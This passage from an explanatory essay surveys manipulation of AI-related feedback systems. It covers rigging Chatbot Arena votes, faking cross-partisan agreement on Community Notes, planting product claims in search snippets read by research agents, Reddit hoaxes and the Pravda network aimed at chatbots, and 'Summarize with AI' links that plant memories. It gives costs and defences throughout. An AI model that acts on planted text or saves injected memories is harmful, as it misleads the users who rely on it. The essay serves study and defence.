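The team then simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker identified the target model with 95% accuracy and voted only after spotting it.

| Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An interaction is any prompt the attacker sends, whether or not a vote follows. Each vote took about 60 interactions because the attacker had to wait for the site to draw the target model. If the site draws two models evenly from about 130, a given model appears in about one contest in 65.

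The 557 votes seem few compared with the 14,514 that the first-placed model already had. The 35,000 interactions are a bigger obstacle. One person doing one a minute for eight hours a day would need 73 days, so in practice the attacker would need a script or many helpers.

### Voting in other models' contests

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the contests that the first attack wastes. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two chatbots can also change the score of a third.

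Suppose the target has won 60 of its 100 contests with another model, which puts it about 70 points ahead. If the attacker votes for that other model in a contest with a third model, the other model's score rises, and the target's rises a little too. The attacker can also vote against whichever model ranks just above the target. This requires recognising both models in every contest, instead of just the target.

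Min and colleagues report that hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's ranking. They count every contest the attacker takes part in, so their figure is comparable to Huang and colleagues' interactions, not to the 557 votes. By that measure, moving up one place had previously taken at least 10,000 interactions. In one demonstration, rigging moved Phi-3-small up 15 places. Without rigging, the model rose only one place while the site collected about 27,000 new votes.

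As a defence, a daily limit on votes from each internet address would seriously hinder an attacker who needs 35,000 interactions, but be much less of an obstacle to one who needs a few hundred.

### Making false votes expensive

Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users. Its developers, working with Huang and colleagues, began to add logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to block bots.

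Without any defences, the attack in Huang and colleagues' simulation would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training classifiers on 200 prompts at $2.20 each. They suggest that the site could ignore votes on repeated prompts or give them less weight. The attacker would then need a new prompt and a new classifier for every interaction, so 35,000 interactions would cost $77,000. This defence would do little against a company that can recognise its own model without a classifier.

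The site can also look for attackers by checking how people vote. Honest visitors broadly agree about which models are better, so an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent soon stands out. But the leaderboard is public, so an attacker can look normal by voting for the higher-ranked model in those contests.

Huang and colleagues propose catching such attackers by publishing slightly incorrect scores. An attacker who copies the scores will repeat their errors, while honest visitors won't. In the team's tests, larger errors made attackers easier to catch but also changed the order of the models more, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish an accurate ranking.

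The operators told Huang and colleagues that they weren't aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is mildly reassuring, but the statement dates from January 2025, and an attacker who imitated ordinary voters would be hard to notice.

The votes directly train only the ranking, so a false vote changes a chatbot only if a developer makes use of it. A developer who had the votes, the prompts and both answers could train on them as preference pairs, which is the data DPO needs. A developer could also use the ranking to choose between versions of a model. Huang and colleagues write that all major developers consider human votes of this kind highly valuable, which makes this second use plausible. They studied only the effect of false votes on the ranking, not on the models that developers later build.

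### How Community Notes scores a note

According to X, Community Notes shows a note publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. Contributors can rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the scoring system, which X adapted from the methods that recommender systems use to predict ratings:

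predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how favourable ratings are overall, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's, f_n, so it is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. X shows the note only if i_n is above 0.40.

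Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints only from how they have rated other notes, and the main disagreement it finds is usually political.

The system also penalises large values when it fits the formula. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for the note term and 0.03 for viewpoints. Because the note term is penalised more heavily, the system attributes a group's votes only partly to the note itself if a shared viewpoint can explain them.

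Suppose a hundred people with a viewpoint of −0.5 all rate a note as helpful, which counts as a rating of 1. If the general and rater terms have their typical values of 0.17 each, they account for 0.34 of the rating and leave 0.66. The best fit attributes about 0.35 of this to viewpoint and 0.28 to the note, with a small error. With a score of 0.28, the note stays hidden, although everyone who rated it liked it. Even a million such votes would raise the score only to 0.29.

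Now suppose that ten people at −0.5 and ten at +0.5 rate another note as helpful. If the system gave this note a viewpoint to match one group, the prediction for the other group would get worse, so the viewpoint term is 0. The note's score is 0.44, and X can show it. Twenty votes from both sides have succeeded where a hundred from one side failed. (The example keeps the raters' own numbers fixed and scales the penalties to a typical note, which had about 69 ratings in Selvam and colleagues' data.)

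The formula is less strict with raters near the middle. If all hundred raters had been at −0.2 instead of −0.5, the note would have scored 0.51 and passed. For such cases, X also requires at least four helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero.

This design makes fake accounts less useful if they all behave alike. An early version of the programme, then called Birdwatch, used a simple majority threshold, so enough accounts on one side could have got any note displayed.

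### Faking a history of disagreement

Community Notes infers a rater's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so an attacker can choose it. Someone with ten accounts could use five to rate notes as a typical left-wing contributor would and five to rate them as a typical right-wing contributor would. If all ten then rate the same note helpful, the system counts this as agreement between people with opposing viewpoints.

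Selvam and colleagues tested this on a copy of the system, using X's public code and data. X publishes ratings about 48 hours after people make them, so an outsider can reconstruct the viewpoint of any older note. For newer notes, the team trained a model to predict the viewpoint from the wording. They then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes to acquire a chosen viewpoint. The accounts' resulting viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers both sides.

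The team then calculated how many ratings an attacker would have to add to get each recent note over the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Note's score before the attack | With viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | With viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
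| Below 0.40 (all hidden notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract assumes that attackers can reach more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts did. For the viewpoints those accounts reached, the figure is 7.0%. In both cases, the attack works best on notes that were already fairly close to passing. It could do almost nothing for the lowest quarter of notes, so a handful of accounts would struggle to promote a note that people on both sides consider bad.

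Selvam and colleagues put the cost at about $30 a note. This covers ten accounts, at $3 each for a month's use of a phone number that X will accept, and 50 cents for the time it takes to cast ten votes. The estimate leaves out building the accounts' rating histories. A thousand earlier ratings at the same 5 cents each would add $50, though the attacker could reuse the accounts. The attacker also has to plan ahead, because accounts must be at least six months old.

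Rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. Scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis, and taking the line's height at zero. If twenty people at −0.5 rate a note as helpful and someone at −1 then rates it as not helpful, the line tilts upwards to the right and its height at zero increases. With the same penalties as before, the note's score rises from 0.24 to about 0.27. The extra vote makes it look as though the note's appeal increases towards the other side, although nobody on that side has rated it.

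### Asking a random sample

The attack gets past the rule about four ratings from each side because the attacker has prepared accounts on both sides. But Selvam and colleagues tested only the core formula, and X has other safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and asks for more ratings if a note then does badly. Both safeguards make it harder to use the same ten accounts for many notes. A note that is shown publicly also attracts new ratings from honest contributors, who may vote it down.

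X added another safeguard because of the study. Contributors can rate any note, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. It now calculates a second score from the ratings it asked for, and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the first. Attackers can rate a note from every account they control, but they can't choose whom X asks.

If X asked only 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need about a thousand accounts to get ten useful ratings, which would cost $3,000 instead of $30. These figures are estimates from the cost formula, not test results. Five of the paper's seven authors work or have worked on Community Notes, which helped them get a defence into use quickly but is also a good reason for outsiders to test that defence.

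The openness of X's system helps both attackers and researchers. Selvam and colleagues note that attackers could train their prediction model on the public data, but they also say the same openness made their own study possible. Meta uses the same kind of scoring system, but Truong and colleagues point out that neither Meta nor TikTok lets outsiders examine its data or algorithm.

### Blocking accurate notes

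An attacker may care more about keeping a note hidden, for example to protect a politician's false claim from correction. Truong and colleagues studied this by running X's public code on invented ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful and which raters were honest. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings.

They first added bad raters who acted independently and voted against any note they thought was helpful enough to pass. When these made up about 12% of the raters, the system showed only unhelpful notes.

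To filter out unreliable raters, Community Notes ignores anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This worked well against small numbers of bad raters. But when they made up about 12% of raters, they changed the verdicts themselves, so their ratings began to look accurate. Meta's filters failed against gaslight trolls in a similar way.

In another set of simulations, coordinated raters attacked only helpful notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note on that side and left those on the other side almost untouched. They needed a smaller share when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate based on viewpoint. Depending on these conditions, 5% to 19% of raters were enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes.

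Such a campaign would leave a visible trace. The share of targeted notes that the system published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the other side's share rose slightly. X could watch for a sudden drop like this, but it would have to know which side each note belonged to, and the system's estimates of that became less accurate during the attack.

These percentages are hard to apply to the real system. About 1.3 million people had rated at least one note by December 2025, and 12% of that is 156,000 accounts. At $3 a month each, they would cost nearly $470,000 a month. Hiding a single note takes far fewer accounts. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many published notes back below the threshold, at least in the core formula.

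Truong and colleagues also found that even when all the raters were honest, the system failed to show roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes in simulations with realistic numbers of ratings. When every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. Most real notes get too few ratings for a confident score, so the system tends not to show them. This caution makes it hard for bad notes to get through, but it also makes good ones easier to block.

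### The most active raters

In the simulations, bad raters voted about as often as anyone else. But on X, 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the roughly 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 that Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*. An attacker with very active accounts might therefore need a much smaller share of accounts than Truong and colleagues' figures imply.

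Nudo and colleagues tested how much Community Notes depends on its most active raters by removing their ratings and running X's code again. Without the ten most active, who make up fewer than one in 100,000 raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status.

The most active tenth of raters were also more polarised than the rest. The researchers judged this from how people rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. This is an indirect measure of political views, since someone who cares only about accuracy might also rate more notes on one side.

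Removing ten busy, honest volunteers would have a similar effect, because many notes are short of ratings, so this doesn't show that the ten people did anything wrong. The researchers also let the system rescore every note, whereas X normally locks a note's status after two weeks. Still, the result suggests that hijacking a few of the busiest accounts could be more useful to an attacker than opening many new ones. X's check that leaves out the top 0.1% of raters, about 1,300 people, should limit this.

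A real campaign may already have taken place on Community Notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to Indicator's investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation there.

### Who may write notes

Under a rule Twitter introduced in 2022, new contributors can rate notes but have to earn the right to write them. To join, they needed a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent rule violations. They started with a rating score of zero and raised it by correctly identifying helpful and unhelpful notes. At a score of five, they could write their own. Anyone who repeatedly wrote notes that others found unhelpful could temporarily lose the right to write them.

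The rule keeps out people who want to cause trouble immediately, but a patient attacker can get through by rating notes the way the majority eventually will, much as a fake account can build up credit under Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter. The attacks on scoring don't require writing notes, because an attacker can wait for someone else to propose a suitable one.

In July 2025 X launched a pilot programme that let developers connect AI note writers. These have to pass an admission test and earn credibility like human writers, and they can't rate other people's notes, according to Analytics India Magazine. The ban on rating is important for security because someone who runs an AI writer can propose many notes but still needs other accounts to approve them.

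AI writers now supply a large share of the Community Notes that X displays. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that they helped increase the number of displayed notes by 86%, mostly on posts for which no human had proposed a note. According to a headline on Indicator's site, eight bots wrote half of all notes.

AI writers' notes are reasonably good. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which 13.07% of an AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The AI was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later, when fewer people were around to rate them. It still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers.

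In February 2026 X began to combine the two in Collaborative Notes, where its chatbot Grok writes a draft and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. At launch, only English posts and top writers qualified, and contributors needed a record of successful notes before they could suggest changes, according to Semana's *Red social X implementa novedad con las notas colaborativas*. Restricting suggestions is sensible because an attacker can use one to request a particular claim or wording, which could give them more control over the draft than a rating does.

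More notes also need more ratings, and the raters are still volunteers. If the number of raters doesn't grow as fast as the number of notes, each note will get fewer ratings, and Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings are generally easier to manipulate. X tries to save raters' time by using AI to predict which notes are most likely to succeed and showing raters those notes.

False ratings on some notes could also affect other notes through AI writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* describes an AI called the Community Writer, which contributors guide, partly through model training, to write notes that match their tastes. An attacker who faked agreement on enough notes might therefore influence what this AI writes about other posts, but human raters still decide whether each of those notes appears.

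## Posts written for AI systems to read

People can also influence an AI system without rating anything, by publishing text that the system will later read. For example, a company might praise its own product in a Reddit discussion, hoping that ChatGPT will repeat the praise. Such text can reach a system's answers by three routes.

| Route | How the text gets in | Who sees the effect | How long it lasts |
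|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer collects the page and trains a model on it | Every user of that model | Until the developer retrains the model |
| Retrieval | The system finds the page when somebody asks a question | Anyone whose question brings up the page | As long as the system keeps finding the page |
| Stored memory | An assistant saves a note after reading a page or following a link | One user | Until somebody deletes the note |

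Researchers often call all three poisoning, but only the training route changes the model's weights, so its damage is the hardest to repair. An operator can block a bad website from retrieval without changing the model. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group that studies influence operations, describes a full retrain as the only fix for bad training data. That may be too pessimistic, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor they had planted.

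### Thirteen words in a search result

A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that these searches kept returning the same few pages, so they protect the agent from a single bad page less than you might expect. The researchers, from Cornell Tech, gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as dating apps and antivirus software. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, most often Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about which of two vacuum cleaners was better.

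Anyone who can comment on such a page can therefore reach many people without knowing how they will phrase their questions. To simulate this, the team took the user-generated page that each agent retrieved most often for a topic. They added about 13 words praising an invented product to the end of the page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with each link. For questions about Mexican food near Austin, the added text recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist.

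| Agent | Altered page came up | Agent mentioned the product, once the page came up | Agent mentioned the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The middle column shows how often a planted sentence persuaded an agent that had read it (38–51%). The last column is the product of the other two and gives the overall rate across all runs, including those in which the agent never saw the page (22–37%). Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rate to 33–46%.

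Results varied widely by topic. When the altered page came up in a search, the agents mentioned an invented roadside assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the altered pages never came up, probably because most search results were from health authorities and similar sites.

### What the test leaves out

Zhang and colleagues used software to alter the search results after the agent had retrieved them. They never posted anything, so the public could not read the false recommendations. This was responsible, but it skipped the steps at which a real attack seems most likely to fail. A moderator might delete the comment before a search engine indexes it, or the search engine might take its snippet from another part of the page.

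If moderators removed half of such comments in time, and a fifth of the rest ended up in the snippet, Co-STORM's 31% would fall to 3%. Both fractions are made up because nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows how much the result depends on them. The team also ran a test in which the agents read whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end. Once a thread came up, the agents still mentioned the product in 30–53% of reports. But Reddit blocks these agents from fetching its pages, so the team had to get the threads from an archive.

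The simulated attacker also had an advantage, since the team chose the pages by watching the agents' searches. An outsider would have to guess which pages to choose by running similar searches. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

The team couldn't attack commercial agents without posting on the real web, but it counted the sources those agents cite. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's (three citations in 176 reports). An attack through Reddit would presumably have far fewer chances to reach OpenAI's agent, unless the agent reads such pages without citing them.

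### Companies on a health forum

Some companies already seem to be trying this. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts.

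The posts don't look like advertisements. In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs writes that a typical campaign starts with a vague question that people have strong opinions about, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Once the discussion is popular, accounts with believable histories mention the brand in passing. Some of these accounts belong to real people who get money or other rewards for taking part, like the paid voters on Digg.

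The moderators' account is good evidence that companies consider chatbots worth targeting, but nobody has measured whether these posts changed any chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated the potential effect by asking Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, again with altered search results. An invented compound appeared in 10% of its reports. That rate is lower than for most of their other topics, partly because the questions were more varied and the altered pages came up only 21.5% of the time, but it is still worrying because people might inject a compound like this.

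### r/poisonai and the rabies story

Another Reddit group, r/poisonai (shortened to r/poison in some reports), openly plants false stories for AI systems to repeat. It started in January 2026 and had between 34,000 and 46,000 members by August, depending on the report. Its anonymous moderator said the only reason for creating it was hatred of generative AI, according to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026). Members write absurd claims in the style of news. One example in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* is that US regulators have ruled that vanilla soy lattes are three-bean soup.

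In June, members spread a story that President Trump had died of rabies after the vice-president bit him. When people asked whether the president was dead, Search Assist, which writes short answers to searches on the search engine DuckDuckGo, repeated the story as fact, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer from DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. A filter that excluded Reddit might not have stopped the story, because another site had already repeated it. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

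The story almost certainly reached the model through retrieval, without changing its weights. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and writes its answer from what it finds.

The group's clearest success so far was getting an invented character into Google's AI summary. In August, Exame found that the summary had an entry for "Dr. Poi Sonai", a pun on "Doctor Poison AI", but it correctly described the character as fictional and the whole thing as an internet joke.

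### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger operation. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the intended readers might be AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

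In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no answer in 18.2%. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Some news outlets, including Meduza (2025), reported that the articles had entered the training data, but the 33.5% figure doesn't establish that, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a story its model never saw in training.

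In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and repeated each prompt four times per chatbot and city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

The citations came almost entirely from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds Pravda because few other sources cover it.

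Other checks also suggest that a question's wording matters a lot. A writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, tried a handful of prompts in November 2025, including some of NewsGuard's, and got no Pravda citations. Maristany de las Casas (2025, *Talking points*) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. Loaded questions produced more of these citations than neutral ones. The one-fifth figure covers Russian state sources in general, not Pravda specifically, and a chatbot can cite a source without agreeing with it.

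### Grooming or gaps

The 33% and 5% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the two tests used different prompts. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard, and the rest included well-known claims that reputable outlets had debunked. They also accuse NewsGuard of choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and of counting some answers as repetition when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders can't check these accusations. The chatbots may also have improved in the six weeks between the tests, for example if their makers had blocked the network after NewsGuard's report.

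The lower figure probably better reflects how a major chatbot answers questions about Russian propaganda in general. Neither figure is much of a guide to everyday use, because few people ask about these stories.

The data-void account convincingly explains where Pravda citations appear, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming worked, the citations would appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. But an attacker who filled gaps would produce the same pattern they found, with citations only where nobody else had written anything. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially, and Lawfare describes how disinformation can exploit them.

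The two accounts are compatible. The network may well be trying to influence chatbots, and it seems to succeed mainly on subjects that others have neglected. The invented animal in the thumbs-up experiment was also such a subject, since the attacker supplied all the ratings on it. The rabies answer is harder to explain this way if AdNews is right about the question people asked, because there was plenty of honest news about a living president.

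Blocking the Pravda network's own sites may not be enough. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes links to those sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes on X. A chatbot that never opens a Pravda page could still read a Wikipedia article that relies on one.

### Planting memories

Many assistants keep notes about a user, such as current projects or preferred formats, and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies using web links to plant recommendations in these notes. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

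Microsoft's researchers checked links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. So many companies probably did this because free software for making the buttons was available.

These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. Its researchers write that results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier.

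The links are hard to defend against because the assistant receives the instruction as if the user had typed it. This weakens one of Microsoft's safeguards, which separates a user's instructions from outside content. Microsoft also filters known attack prompts and lets users view and delete what Copilot has stored. Deletion works, but someone who clicked a button weeks ago has little reason to check what was stored.

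Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested a related attack with the instruction placed in a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false claim about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand, which may affect its advice or actions in a later conversation. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, saving 15 false memories in 200 tests where the memory was meant to influence its actions.

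Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory in a later session, it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of the tests that involved actions, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this stage separately, so the figure excludes attacks that fail because the assistant never saves or retrieves the memory. When they combined all the stages for assistants that use a separate program to manage memory, the attack changed conversational behaviour in 41–74% of tests.

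None of this changes the model's weights. The false memory is a line of text in one person's account, so it doesn't affect other users of the same model, and an attacker has to reach each user separately.

### Looking for changed weights

It's much harder to find evidence that planted web pages have changed a model itself. To look for it, DFRLab first searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. The archive contained 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release has about two billion items, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up 0.002% of it.

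For the second step, the researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, would reproduce a known article when given its opening sentence. This works best on a base model, which hasn't been trained as a chat assistant and only continues the text it receives. They used a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.

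So text from a state propaganda outlet did change the weights of a released model. But this doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would repeat the claim to someone who asked about laboratories, and nobody has shown that RT wrote the article for AI systems to read. Most of the Pravda articles are too recent for the test, because the model's training data ends in December 2023.

Getting into the archive isn't enough, either. A site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, had nearly 10,000 archived pages, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the text the researchers tested. Meta may have filtered the pages out. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites, were archived without their text because they load it with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

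DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models. The Doppelgänger result makes that look too confident. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough to poison a model of any size, but those documents trained models to respond to a rare trigger. Pravda's stories have to compete with everything else the training data contains about Ukraine.

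Posts written for AI systems may have less competition in languages other than English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in training data, found that state outlets supply up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. This is ordinary government publishing rather than a campaign to plant text, but a model trained on it has far fewer independent sources to offset it.

A good test for poisoned weights would use a false detail that appears only in the planted pages, like the name Sol Azteca. The tester would switch off web search and memory, ask a question that doesn't contain the detail, and see whether the model supplies it. A version trained before the pages existed should not. The developer could get stronger evidence by training two copies of a small model, one with the pages and one without. Outsiders can run only the first test, and only if the developer keeps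 the older version available. The rabies story would now make a poor test, because so many news sites have reported on the hoax that a future model could learn about it from them.

None of the studies above shows that planted posts changed a deployed chatbot's answers by altering its weights. This is partly because developers disclose so little about their training data, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

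Text that a chatbot retrieves could also enter its training data indirectly. If the chatbot repeats a claim from a planted page and the user clicks thumbs-up, the whole conversation may enter the data for the next version. The claim could then remain in the model even after the page disappears from the web. Nobody has reported a case of this, and an operator would have trouble recognising one because the user's rating would be honest.

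### What platforms and AI companies do

Reddit has the most direct means of limiting planted posts, since it can remove them for every AI system at once. It uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour and starts checking accounts at sign-up. According to Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*, Reddit detects about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and has revoked nearly 2 million inauthentic votes. It also estimates that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. These figures don't show how much spam gets through, or how much of it targets AI systems.

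Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the group is clearly satire, so its posts generally wouldn't count as misleading under Reddit's rules. The rule is reasonable for human readers, who can see the group's name and the tone of its other posts, but an AI system may retrieve a single sentence without either. An operator could solve this particular problem by excluding the group from its system's searches.

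The moderators of r/biohackers now confine discussion of peptides and hormones to weekly threads, which gives them fewer places to watch. Jacobs quotes one moderator who sees a real risk that too much moderation will punish people who mean no harm.

Wikipedia relies on volunteers to spot and undo bad edits. They do this well on popular pages, but Zhang and colleagues describe an editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia. Nobody discovered them for more than a decade because few readers knew enough about the subjects to object. Data voids are useful to attackers for the same reason.

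AI companies can filter pages before training, which TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives as a reason why poisoning a commercial model is harder than its advocates hope. For retrieval, the simplest defence is to exclude sites where anyone can write. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience, which is often why people search Reddit.

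Filters that flag text surprising to a language model did badly. The planted sentences were less surprising than what real people had written, so such a filter would throw out honest comments first. The team also compared poisoned reports with clean ones on the same topic, but a single added recommendation changed a report too little to stand out.

A company could instead have a language model check each user-generated snippet for signs of promotion. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would increase an agent's model calls by 7–11%, but they don't report how many planted sentences it would catch. The check would also sometimes reject honest praise from customers.

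## How the cases separate trusted from untrusted sources

A dishonest rating looks just like an honest one, so an operator has to tell them apart by other means, such as the account that submitted the rating or the rating's effect on the system. How much protection this gives depends on who can contribute and how much one contribution can change the system.

| System | Who can contribute | What one contribution can change | How often it updates | What an attack takes | Main limit on attackers |
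|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | Anyone who can send mail | The scores of the words in one email | Weekly, in the experiment | 101 very long emails | Testing each message before learning from it |
| Webmail reports | Anyone with an account | How the filter treats similar mail | Undisclosed | Accounts, allegedly $15 per thousand at Hotmail | Caps on each account |
| Network monitor | Anyone who can send traffic across the network | The learned pattern of normal traffic | Weekly | 5% more traffic each week for three weeks | Medians in place of variances |
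| MovieLens | Anyone with an account | Predictions for people with similar tastes | At the next prediction | 25 to 100 fake profiles | The number of fake accounts |
| BlenderBot 3 | Any adult in the United States | One example among many thousands | In large batches | Unknown | Users' records and paid labels |
| ChatGPT | Any user who clicks a thumb | One rated conversation | Five major updates in GPT-4o's first year | Unknown (200 examples in a test on a small model) | Other reward signals |
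| Composer | Users of the code editor | The reward for one piece of work | About every five hours | Roughly $140 a day for 1% of the data | Tests before release |
| Chatbot Arena | Any visitor | The scores of two models, and others slightly | When the site refits its scores | 557 votes to move the top model down one place | Hidden names and limits on voting speed |
| Community Notes | Accounts at least six months old | One note's score | Until the note's status locks | About $30 a note | Agreement between opposing raters |
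| Research agents | Anyone who can post on a web page | Answers that draw on that page | At the next search | One added sentence | Moderators and blocked sites |

These costs aren't directly comparable because the Hotmail price is an allegation, the Composer figure is a rough calculation from list prices, and most of the others come from simulations. But few of these attacks would be expensive for a company with something to sell. They differ more in how far the damage spreads. Thirty dollars spent on Community Notes affects one note, while a falsehood in a chatbot's weights can reach everyone who asks about the subject.

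### Checking who gets in

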